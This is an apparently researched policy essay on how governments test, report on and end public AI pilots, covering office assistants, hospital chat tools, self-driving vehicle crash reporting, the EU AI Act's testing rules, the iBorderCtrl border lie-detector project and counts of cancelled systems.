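The US federal government has since launched its own chatbot, and again a journalist tested it in public. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found both right and wrong answers. Such tests can expose particular faults, but users need to know how often the chatbot is wrong on the questions they actually ask.

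### When an office tool needs a safety trial

Officials could reply that GOV.UK Chat and the asylum tool are special cases, and that an assistant that helps a civil servant write emails is closer to a spellchecker than to a medical device. They could also argue that a safety trial would cost more than the mistakes it prevented, and that a professional reads everything before it is sent.

A survey about time and satisfaction is adequate for many uses, though it should still subtract wasted effort from the time saved. Someone who asks Copilot to make an email more polite knows what the email should say and will see at once if the meaning has changed. Users can also quickly judge the results of brainstorming, correcting grammar or making an image for a slide. In all these cases, a mistake that the user misses does little harm.

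People use summaries to avoid reading the original, so they can't easily see what a summary leaves out. In DBT's diaries, the most common use of Copilot was transcribing or summarising meetings, and in almost half of those cases people spent less time checking the result than they would have without Copilot. Some interviewees said they didn't check every output thoroughly, especially if they weren't going to share it. Skipping thorough checks is harmless for private notes, but not for notes that become the official record of a disciplinary hearing.

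Mistakes in ordinary office work can harm people outside the office. In a small test by the UK Department for Business and Trade, people analysed spreadsheets less accurately with Copilot, and a wrong figure could help decide which areas get funding. Mistakes could also harm jobseekers when work coaches use AI to advise them, and patients when staff in US veterans' hospitals use general chat tools.

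The product's name is therefore a poor guide to its risk. One Copilot licence covers both polite emails and disciplinary records, and once a department has bought it, staff don't need permission to move from one to the other. A department could approve harmless uses after a light trial and require a count of errors before staff use the tool for riskier ones. For summaries, it could plant mistakes in a few hundred test cases and record how many staff catch. The Home Office could do this with old asylum interviews, without putting any claimant at risk.

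## How failures in pilots are reported

Tests on old cases can show how often staff catch a tool's mistakes. Once people depend on the tool, though, someone has to notice each new failure, write it down and send it to a person who can act on it. Whether this happens depends largely on reporting rules, many of which governments wrote for other purposes, such as finding faulty brakes or defective pacemakers.

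Suppose an AI scribe in a clinic records a dose of 50 milligrams when the doctor said 15. A usable report would describe the error and how serious it was, including whether a pharmacist caught it or the patient collapsed. It would identify the software version, because the fault may be new or already fixed. It would also give the number of notes the scribe had drafted, so that readers can calculate an error rate.

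Reporting rules should specify who must report a failure, to whom and by when, and whether the report will be public. If reporting is optional, a clinic that discloses its failures looks more dangerous than one that hides them. A deadline gives a regulator the chance to intervene before the pilot ends, and publication lets other hospitals learn from the mistake. None of the main regimes that apply to AI pilots meets all of these requirements.

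| Regime | Who must report, and how soon | Software version | Denominator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order for automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators, within five days for serious crashes | Yes, but companies can ask to keep it secret | No | Yes |
| California's reports on test drivers taking over | Companies testing vehicles, once a year | No | Miles driven | Yes |
| British permits for self-driving passenger services | Permit holders, as each permit requires | Depends on the permit | Depends on the permit | Partly |
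| UK medical device incidents | Manufacturers, within 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes | Only in separate reports to the regulator | Mainly safety notices |
| US medical device incidents | Manufacturers, usually within 30 days; hospitals, within 10 working days | Not always | No | Yes |
| EU tests of high-risk AI | The company running the test, within 2, 10 or 15 days | Not specified in the Act | Not required | Only if the company agrees |

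### Crashes and takeovers

Before 2021, the American vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, had limited and inconsistent information about crashes involving automated driving, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). In June 2021, it ordered companies to report these crashes. According to the Department of Transportation, the order applies to vehicle and equipment manufacturers and to operators. It also covers prototypes, including the experimental shuttles that cities have tried.

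Companies must report a crash if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and someone died, went to hospital or was hit while walking or cycling, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. The 30-second window means a company must still report such a crash if the software handed control to a human just before impact.

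In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, up from one, which is still fast enough for a regulator to suspend a dangerous pilot. They no longer have to report some less serious crashes. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the order kept its basic structure but that some duties became much lighter. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said companies could now "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

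A bigger weakness, dating from 2021, is that companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drove, so the reports alone don't give a crash rate. Researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers only because the company chose to publish its mileage. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash, which can make the totals in its charts too high. The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property, so a passenger's fall like the one in Columbus probably wouldn't count.

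Someone also has to check the reports that operators are required to file. In October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The operator, Cruise, was a commercial company with a permit from California but no state funding. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

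Each year, companies that test self-driving cars in California have reported how far they drove and how often the system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety, known as disengagements. Journalists and companies have often ranked the cars by the ratio of miles to disengagements. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. The year before, it reported about one every 200 miles. Waymo, which drove 13 times as far as Baidu in 2019, had one every 13,000 miles.

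Baidu's ninetyfold gain in one year probably has a lot to do with where the cars drove and what the company counted, though its software may also have improved. Companies choose the roads and judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company can also improve its ratio by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, which puts more cautious companies at a disadvantage. The ratio also leaves out what would probably have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. In 2025 the state proposed replacing these reports with ones on more specific events, such as system failures.

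In Britain, much of what pilots must report will depend on permits that officials have not yet written. The Automated Vehicles Act lets ministers decide what information a permit holder must collect and share. Permit holders must also publish reports on how they protect passengers, but the Act doesn't set a standard crash form or require them to publish mileage. Once the full rules take effect in 2027, withholding safety information can be a crime, and independent inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame. Older trials such as CAVForth ran under a code that called for onboard data recorders but did not create a public record of incidents.

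### Missed cancers and hospital chat tools

Since June 2025, British device manufacturers have had tighter deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator. They must report within 15 days, within 10 if someone died or became seriously ill unexpectedly, and within two if there is a serious threat to public health. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers more time but publishes individual reports in a searchable database.

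Reporting systems work best when a device visibly breaks. If software and a radiologist both miss a tumour, nothing has broken, and the doctor who finds the cancer a year later may not know that software read the first X-ray. Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 FDA reports about devices that use AI. They thought AI might have contributed to the problem in 108, but couldn't tell in another 148 because the reports contained too little information.

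General chat tools may escape device rules. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system, lets staff use two of them, its own VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patient information. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General warned in its *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with the system's patient safety centre.

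The inspectors then searched the safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Yet staff were using the tools for patient care. Of 135 prompts they had shared with colleagues, 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes.

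The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%. If uncorrected, 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment, which is about seven per 1,000 sentences. The VA's tools may do better, but it is hard to believe that they caused no errors. More likely, nobody could recognise the errors as AI errors, because the reporting form had no category for AI and nothing in a patient's record showed which notes a chat tool had drafted.

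The VA was also piloting an AI scribe for consultation notes, with more safeguards than it applied to the chat tools that everyone could already use. It classed the scribe as high-impact, which meant testing before use and continued monitoring. It did not class the chat tools as high-impact, although staff used them for similar work, because its AI leaders thought of them as search engines. The VA Office of Inspector General called that analogy flawed because chat tools write new documents instead of finding existing ones.

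After the January warning, the patient safety centre planned to add an AI category, which it had first requested in 2025, to the reporting form. The department accepted the inspectors' three recommendations, one of them only in principle, and set a target date of April 2027. Until staff can label AI errors, a lack of reports is not evidence that the tools are safe.

### Registers of tools

Outside health and transport, governments have mostly built registers of AI tools. Britain's is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies describe what a tool does, what data it uses, how staff oversee it and what could go wrong. Central departments must complete one for each tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. This requirement generally excludes an assistant that only drafts internal emails.

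Departments were slow to publish records under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025, when the standard had been compulsory for almost a year. Departments have published more since then, but even a complete register would not be a record of failures, because the template has room for a tool's performance and expected risks but not for a log of what went wrong.

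The American equivalent is an annual inventory. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies to list AI uses that are in development, in a pilot, in full use or retired. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. By comparing inventories from several years, outsiders can see that a pilot disappeared, though they may have to ask why.

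### The American exemption for pilots

The same office sets rules for AI that has a significant effect on people's rights or safety. In a memorandum known as M-25-21, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, required agencies to adopt seven practices for such high-impact uses:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, including an independent review within the agency
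- monitoring for harm
- training for the staff who operate the tool
- human oversight
- a chance for people to appeal
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the tool. But pilots are exempt from all seven practices if they meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track that certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice, "when possible". The agency must still apply the seven practices "where practicable".

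Some exemption makes sense because an agency can't complete its testing under real conditions without letting someone use the tool. But monitoring for harm is one of the main reasons to run a pilot, and a person who loses a benefit because of a pilot needs an appeal as much as anyone else. The fourth condition could preserve both protections, but the agency decides what is practicable.

Exempt pilots don't have to follow the seven practices, so the duty to shut down tools that violate them has little force for these pilots. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. The official who certifies a pilot comes closest to having the authority to stop it, but is also supposed to "champion" the agency's AI goals and so has a reason to let it continue.

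Outside a pilot, an agency needs a waiver to skip one of the practices. It must justify the waiver with a written risk assessment, report it to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. Vought did not require agencies to publish a summary of a pilot's certification. An agency can therefore avoid more safeguards with less public explanation by calling a project a pilot. Agencies can still apply safeguards during a pilot, as the VA did with its scribe.

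### Europe's rules for testing on the public

The European Union's AI Act takes almost the opposite approach by adding duties when companies test high-risk AI on people outside a laboratory. Under Article 60, a company must get a national authority to approve its testing plan. In countries that allow it, 30 days without an answer counts as approval. The company must also register the test. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it once for another six if it explains why.

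Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. It must report any serious incident to the authority, usually within 15 days, and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the test. The authority can inspect without warning, demand changes, or suspend or end the test, whereas M-25-21 gives no independent body the power to stop a pilot.

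However, the Act doesn't require a stopping rule or a denominator. Each entry in the register is closed to the public unless the company agrees to open it. Police, migration and border tests go into a separate restricted section. A national authority might learn a great deal from a failed test while a town considering the same system never hears about it.

The testing rules may not matter much for another year. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The testing rules still appear to start in August 2026, as originally planned, but a company has little reason to seek approval for a test while it can fully deploy the same system without meeting the high-risk requirements.

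### The lie detector at the border

An earlier European pilot, iBorderCtrl, shows how little the public can learn when reporting depends on the organisers. The EU paid its full €4.5 million cost from September 2016 to August 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*. Before a trip, travellers would answer an animated border guard's questions by webcam. Software would analyse their tiny facial movements to estimate whether they were lying, and a human guard would make the final decision.

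Minkin and Brandner (2024) found in *Borderline decisions?* that the software's developers reported accuracy of up to about 75% in laboratory studies with 30 and 39 people. Most participants were European men, although the system was meant for people from outside the EU. Psychologists also disagree about whether the facial movements it analyzes reveal lies at all.

Even 75% accuracy would be poor at a border. Suppose the software correctly classifies 75% of both liars and honest travellers, and one traveller in 100 lies. Among 10,000 travellers, it would catch 75 of the 100 liars and wrongly flag 2,475 honest people, so about 97% of its warnings would be false. A pilot that counted those warnings could have settled fairly cheaply whether the software was accurate enough for border use.

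Border guards in Hungary, Latvia and Greece tested the system. CORDIS's official closing summary, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, says the work "validated the basic concept" and mentions promising results, but gives no error rate. CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System* lists the project's public outputs as two flyers, two communication reports, a website and some academic papers.

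Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later sat in the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for the project's documents. The agency released one in full and part of another, according to *EU*, a commentary by the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19. It refused the rest to protect the commercial interests of the companies and institutions involved, and Breyer sued in March 2019. According to Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the withheld material covered ethical and legal concerns, the risk of stigmatising groups, and false positives and false negatives.

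The EU's General Court ruled partly in his favor in December 2021. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the agency had ignored part of his request and wrongly withheld passages on general questions that any such system would raise. Companies could not make a document secret just by marking it confidential. But the agency could protect information about this particular system, and the judges found no overriding public interest in releasing it. They reasoned that the project's duty to publish its results already met the public's interest in them.

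That reasoning looks weak in hindsight, since Minkin and Brandner reported in 2024 that the results of the border tests were still not public. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023. According to De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, the judges held that public funding alone does not override commercial secrecy. They also found two errors in the lower court's reasoning, though neither changed the outcome. The lower court had wrongly treated officials' access to information as a substitute for public access, and a project's legal duty to respect fundamental rights as proof that it had done so.

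The judgments still made some of the record public. Patrick Breyer published the documents he won access to and argued, in *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, that project results are no longer automatically trade secrets. He is a campaigner describing his own case, but the court's summary supports the main point that agencies must examine what they withhold.

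The missing error rate may never have been measured. In *False incrimination and discrimination?*, Patrick Breyer says that when he asked about false accusations and bias in 2020, the responsible commissioner promised public reports later that year. He says the commissioner eventually admitted that the project had not measured its error rate, or whether the rate was higher for some groups. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether the project had an unfavourable result or no result at all.

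The European Commission still defends research of this kind. *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut* (Bonini, 2026) describes a newer EU-funded tool that looks for signs of deception in blinking, gestures and laughter. The migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, said that funding research does not imply deployment, and that the work had improved understanding of the technology's limitations and reliability. He also denied that the Commission had funded projects specifically to develop lie detectors for border checks. Officials may well have learned something from the research, but nobody else can check what they learned without published error rates.

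### Whether publicity discourages candour

According to Patrick Breyer, the research agency argued in court that public comments taken out of context could put the project's partners under pressure. A broader concern is that if every mistake makes the news, nurses and safety drivers may stop reporting mistakes. The official record would then look better even as the system became more dangerous.

Aviation provides good evidence that fear of punishment discourages people from reporting mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same mistake. That airline had warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed. The US aviation regulator then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant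 to confess to the body that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

NASA's aviation safety reporting scheme has received more than two million reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it publishes reports in a database, and aircraft pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. In Denmark, reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 after a 2001 law protected them from punishment. That increase is too large to dismiss, although confidentiality may not explain all of it because the law changed several things at once.

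This evidence supports publishing what happened while hiding who reported it. NASA's protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Airlines must report accidents to investigators, who publish their findings and name the aircraft and the airline. Voluntary reports can't provide a reliable failure rate because nobody knows how many events went unreported. An AI pilot project therefore still needs its own count of errors and uses.

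AI pilots could follow the same division. If a nurse reports that an AI scribe wrote down the wrong dose, her name should not reach the press or her manager. The product, the version and the number of notes it had drafted should be public. The supplier may lose sales, but another hospital may be about to buy the same software.

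## How often pilots were ended, and why

Nobody keeps a full register of public AI pilots, so we don't know what share of them governments have ended, or how often safety was the reason. The American inventories come closest, but agencies don't have to include their reasons for retiring a tool. According to the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, most government AI efforts are still exploratory or in a pilot phase, with limited documentation.

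To calculate how often public bodies end pilots because of harm or dangerous error, we would divide the number ended for those reasons by the number of all pilots that began in a given period and have had time to finish. The second number would include pilots that expanded and those that quietly expired.

It would also help to know how many pilots revealed serious harm, and what share of those a government ended. A government whose pilots rarely cause serious harm will end few of them for safety reasons, which alone doesn't show that it is careless.

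### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The best list so far is in *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab, a research group. The group asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. By September 2020 it had found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies had cancelled, paused or banned. The list includes some data-matching systems that few people would now call AI, and it predates the spread of chatbots based on large language models.

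North America had 33 of the systems, Britain 10, the rest of Europe 11, and Australia and New Zealand seven. More than half (32) were for policing and the law, 12 for welfare and benefits, and five for child protection. Only one was in health care, so the list provides little evidence about hospital pilots.

Only nine of the 61 ended after a pilot or test. Public bodies dropped three during development and 31 after putting them into use. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. Excluding these 18, about one in five cases (nine of 43) ended after a pilot or test. Perhaps governments had skipped the pilot stage or run pilots that missed serious faults. Journalists are also less likely to hear about a small pilot that fails than about a working system that harms people.

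| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
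| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

The factors overlap, with an average of 2.4 per system. Doubts about effectiveness came up most often, but officials could raise these without formally testing the system. Redden and colleagues often could not tell how much a single factor, such as press coverage, had influenced a decision.

Evidence does seem to have mattered in two of the trials. In 2014, Los Angeles County tested a tool called AURA, but only on past reports of child abuse. A county report later criticised its 95% false positive rate, which could have swamped social workers with needless investigations, and the county did not adopt the tool. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked outside researchers to review PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, while police were testing it. Their review informed the state's decision to drop the system.

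### Later counts

Two later studies drew on databases of AI incidents, which cover companies as well as governments. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found that the owners had abandoned the algorithm in 24 cases (60%). But they chose cases with plenty of public documentation, and their sample could not include pilots that nobody campaigned against. They also suspected that organisations had undisclosed reasons for abandoning algorithms, such as costs or shareholder pressure.

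Chappidi and Singh (2026) give the newest count in *To Build or Not to Build*. In October 2025 they searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems. About 85% had been in full use, and only about 5% were in a pilot. Ethical concerns such as bias or surveillance contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions to abandon a system, and poor performance contributed to 23. They excluded systems that were later revived, such as Uber's self-driving cars, which stopped in Tempe, Arizona, but later ran again in Pittsburgh.

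Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, and the answers were quite different. The respondents described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been. Technical or data problems played a part in 14 of these 17 cases and ethical concerns in only three. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the reasons found depend on the source, since the press is more likely to report a scandal than a project that ran out of usable data.

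According to Tech Monitor, The Guardian learned through freedom of information requests that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had dropped six AI prototypes after difficulties with scaling, reliability and testing. They included A-cubed and Aigent, a tool for processing disability benefits, both of which the department had presented as successes.

Researchers register most clinical trials, so it is possible to estimate how often they end early, while public pilots have no comparable count. *Trial Factors Associated With Completion of Clinical Trials Evaluating AI* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) covers 536 AI trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that had either finished or stopped early by December 2023. Of these, 51 (9.5%) had stopped early. The most common reasons were administrative, such as logistics or a lack of money (22 trials), and trouble recruiting participants (13). Only three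 of the 536 trials stopped because of poor interim results.

That figure shows that researchers rarely end an AI trial early because of what they have found, even in medicine, where stopping rules are familiar. It doesn't measure how many AI tools did badly, because a trial can run to its planned end and still have disappointing results, as LungIMPACT did with chest X-rays.

### How 20 public pilots turned out

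The table sorts 20 publicly funded AI pilots by the main reason for what happened to them. It leaves out trials still running, such as EDITH, and those whose effect on later decisions is unclear, such as MASAI and the Shreveport policing experiment.

| Main reason | Pilot | Planned end | Ended or expanded | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-set test failed | Models predicting risk to children, England | End of the study | Never in live use | Researchers, who had no power over councils |
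| Harm or error found | EasyMile shuttles, Columbus | Unclear | February 2020 | Federal vehicle regulator |
| Harm or error found | Automated shuttles, North Carolina | Unclear | 2023 | State transport department |
| Harm or error found | Smart Check, Amsterdam | Unclear | November 2023 | Alderman, then the city council |
| Legal ruling or public pressure | None | | | |
| Little use | CAVForth buses, Scotland | End of project funding | February 2025 | Stagecoach |
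| Money | MyCity chatbot, New York | Unclear | January 2026 (announced) | New mayor |
| Superseded | Redbox, Caddy, Medguard and Parlex, UK | Unclear | By April 2026 | DSIT |
| Expired as planned | iBorderCtrl, EU | August 2019 | August 2019 | Nobody; the grant ended |
| Unclear | A-cubed and Aigent, UK | Unclear | By 2025 | Department for Work and Pensions |
| Expanded | Live facial recognition, London | Unclear | January 2020 | Metropolitan Police |
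| Expanded | Chest X-ray software, England | Unclear | June 2026 | Ministers |
| Expanded | Asylum interview summaries, UK | Unclear | By October 2026 | Home Office |
| Expanded | GOV.UK Chat | Unclear | January 2026 | Government Digital Service |
| Expanded | Microsoft 365 Copilot, UK | December 2024 | By May 2026 | Individual departments |
| Expanded | Summaries of probation meetings, England and Wales | Unclear | August 2025 (announced) | Ministry of Justice |
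| Expanded | Autonomous bus, Cambridge | Unclear | After June 2025 | UK government |

Seven of the 20 pilots in the table expanded and 13 did not. Of those 13, only the models predicting risk to children failed a numerical test set in advance, and social workers had never used them. No live pilot ended because it failed such a test. Smart Check came closest, because Amsterdam had set a condition about discrimination. Three pilots ended mainly because of harm or error, and DSIT closed four tools as superseded.

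Sorting by main reason hides some overlap. Errors also counted against MyCity, campaigners had opposed Smart Check, and Medguard had done badly in tests.

Only four of the 20 pilots had a planned end that is easy to confirm. If a faulty pilot has no end date, officials can leave it running without making a formal decision, as New York did with MyCity.

One way to test the momentum view is to split the 20 pilots by their results. Nine had a clearly unfavourable finding about how well the system worked: the models predicting risk to children, the two shuttle trials, Smart Check, MyCity, Medguard, the X-ray software, facial recognition and the asylum summaries. Governments expanded three of these nine and four of the other 11, most of which had no published safety result.

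The two shares are almost the same, as the momentum view predicts, but there are far too few pilots to settle the question. Even if a bad finding halved a pilot's chance of expansion, there would still be about a one in five chance that at least three of nine pilots with bad findings would expand.

These cases are also not a random sample. We know about most of them because they were documented, for example in an evaluation, an audit or a newspaper investigation. Fifteen of the 20 are British, including all seven that expanded. The table shows that governments sometimes end pilots for safety reasons and sometimes expand them despite bad results, but it can't show how often they do either.

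### Why published trials look so successful

Medical AI provides a benchmark for how often trials report positive results. The newest review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), classed 40 of 54 randomised trials (74%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. An earlier review of 39 trials, cited in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, found 77% positive.

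The single negative trial tested two symptom checkers on 600 patients waiting to see a rheumatologist in Germany. The tools were right about whether the patient had an inflammatory disease in only 58% and 52% of cases.

A positive result doesn't necessarily mean that patients were safer or healthier. One trial counted as positive because people were more satisfied with an exercise app that used AI than with one that didn't. In 12 of the 54 trials, the control group got no treatment or went on a waiting list, which makes a positive result easier to get. A neutral result can mean that the AI did what the researchers hoped. One trial aimed to show that an AI coach for people at risk of diabetes did about as well as a human coach. It did, within a margin the researchers had set in advance, but Ceccarelli and colleagues classed the result as neutral.

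Trials that never reach a journal are a bigger problem. When researchers or journals favour good results over bad ones, known as publication bias, the published record looks better than the research as a whole. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 randomised AI trials that finished before 2021. Within three years, researchers had disclosed the results of only 27 (36%), either in a journal or on ClinicalTrials.gov. The search relied on registration numbers, so it may have missed papers that didn't give one.

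Suppose both findings applied to the same 100 trials. Researchers would have published 36, of which about 27 would be positive. Outsiders wouldn't know the results of the other 64, so the true share of positive results could be anywhere from 27%, if all 64 had failed, to 91%, if all had succeeded. Readers can't assume that the unpublished trials resemble the published ones, though they aren't necessarily worse, since researchers also run out of time and money.

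Government pilots probably have a similar problem, though nobody has measured it. In a survey for the National Audit Office's *Evaluating government spending* (2021), six of 16 departmental chief analysts said they could publish findings promptly in only some or a few cases.

### How many large projects had a serious evaluation

A project can't fail an evaluation if none is planned. The National Audit Office reported that only nine of the British government's 108 largest and most complex projects had robust evaluation in 2019, and 77 had no evaluation arrangements. The nine accounted for 8% of the £432 billion in planned spending.

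Coverage has improved since then. The Evaluation Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) judged that 34% of 227 major projects had robust evaluation plans. Big construction projects did best, at 68%. Of the 26 information and communications technology projects, the group closest to AI, six (23%) had robust plans. The 2019 review looked specifically at whether projects planned to measure their effects, and on that narrower question the 2025 figure was 31%.

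Some project teams had started planning too late to collect the data they needed. Others reported that senior staff saw evaluation as a luxury when they were under pressure to deliver.

There is no newer figure. According to the UK government's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026), major projects must now publish their business cases, including their evaluation plans, and enter their evaluations in the public Evaluation Registry. These rules should raise the share, but the government does not plan to publish its next full review until the year ending March 2028.

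These figures are only a rough guide to AI pilots. A three-month chatbot trial is far too small to count as a major project and may be much easier to evaluate than a railway. A good plan also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Still, if only six of the government's 26 largest technology projects had a sound plan, it would be surprising if most small AI pilots did.

### Four explanations for a low rate

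If governments rarely end pilots for safety reasons, the systems may be safe, or weak ones may have dropped out before the pilot stage. The people running the pilots may not have looked for harm, or officials may have overridden their findings. Any of these explanations can produce the same rate. For example, four imaginary departments could each start 100 pilots and end two because of harm, with a different explanation for each.

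| Department | Proposals rejected after early tests | Pilots started | Pilots that measured harm | Pilots that found too much harm | Pilots ended because of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its systems are safe | 5 | 100 | 90 | 2 | 2 |
| It screens out weak systems | 150 | 100 | 90 | 2 | 2 |
| It doesn't look for harm | 5 | 100 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| It overrides bad findings | 5 | 100 | 90 | 30 | 2 |

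The first two departments are doing well. The third probably has other dangerous systems that it hasn't noticed, and the fourth has kept 28 systems that it knows are dangerous.

Some of the systems were probably safe. GOV.UK Chat withstood every recorded attempt to trick it, and London's facial recognition now gives far fewer false alerts than it did in the trials. But safety is a poor general explanation for why pilots continued, because public bodies cancelled 31 systems on the Data Justice Lab's list after they had begun using them. For example, a system for detecting benefit fraud in Michigan is reported to have falsely accused 40,000 people within two years.

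**There is some direct evidence that weak systems were dropped before the pilot stage.** At least nine of the 12 abandoned projects in Chappidi and Singh's survey ended before anyone outside the development team used the system, often because of poor data or a badly defined problem. Los Angeles County screened AURA by testing it on old cases, which revealed the tool's false alarms without harming a family. A count of failed pilots leaves out these endings, so a government with very good early tests could look as if it never stopped anything. But Michigan's experience shows that screening doesn't always work.

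**Nobody looked for harm.** This explanation has the most evidence. The British trials of Copilot did not measure how often it made serious errors, and the safety reporting form in American veterans' hospitals had no category for AI. Regulated products have a related gap. The article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 of the devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered prospective trial. Manufacturers may have tested the others only for accuracy on stored images.

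**Officials overrode the findings.** The chest X-ray rollout and London's facial recognition fit this description at least partly, though in both cases officials had arguments for going ahead. Five of the 17 projects in Chappidi and Singh's survey, including a system for detecting disease outbreaks, continued although the person describing them thought they should have stopped. Australia kept robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, for nearly four years despite critical reviews and press reports about the harm it was doing. The National Audit Office also cites a 2019 internal British government review, which found that it was hard to overcome the temptation to use evaluation to justify policies already chosen. How often officials override findings is hard to judge, because outsiders can see it only when a bad finding becomes public.

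Different explanations may hold in different fields. Early screening is more plausible for medical devices, which regulators check, than for office assistants.

### Records that would separate them

A government could find out which explanation fits by keeping a few facts about every AI pilot from the day it is approved:

- whether anyone counted dangerous errors, and over how many uses
- what the count was, and what limit the organisers had set
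- who decided what happened next, on what date and for what reason

It would also need a list of the proposals it rejected before the pilot stage, with the reasons. With those records, anyone could fill in the table of departments with real numbers. A high share of pilots with no error count would suggest harm that nobody looked for, and a high share that expanded after exceeding their limit would suggest that limits were being overridden.

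Error counts that departments collect themselves may be too low, so outsiders would also need to retest some of the systems that expanded. If they chose the systems at random and found few serious faults, the case that the systems were safe would be much stronger. Random choice matters because journalists and campaigners tend to test the tools they already suspect.

Most of these records could go in Britain's existing Evaluation Registry. In 2021 the National Audit Office recommended that the government publish which programmes it had continued, changed or stopped because of evaluations. The review due by March 2028 will cover how many major projects have evaluations and how good those evaluations are. The UK government has not said that the review will also cover what happened to projects with bad results.

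## How to design trials of frontier AI that can stop a deployment

Governments are trying frontier models in their own services, and American officials test some models before companies release them. The UK government is working with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, on an assistant for GOV.UK, and is developing a national AI tutoring programme. The Government Digital Service describes the Exemplars as "stepping stones" to this larger phase, but names no result that would halt the tutoring. Pupils who rely on the tutor might do worse when they have to work without it. Schools could check for this with ordinary exams if they started using the tutor at different times, in random order.

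In December 2026 the UK government announced that an AI trial had found more than 1,300 security flaws across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). Judging the tool would also require knowing how many of its warnings were false and how many flaws it missed. Such a tool also creates a risk, because an attacker who obtained its list of flaws would know where to break in.

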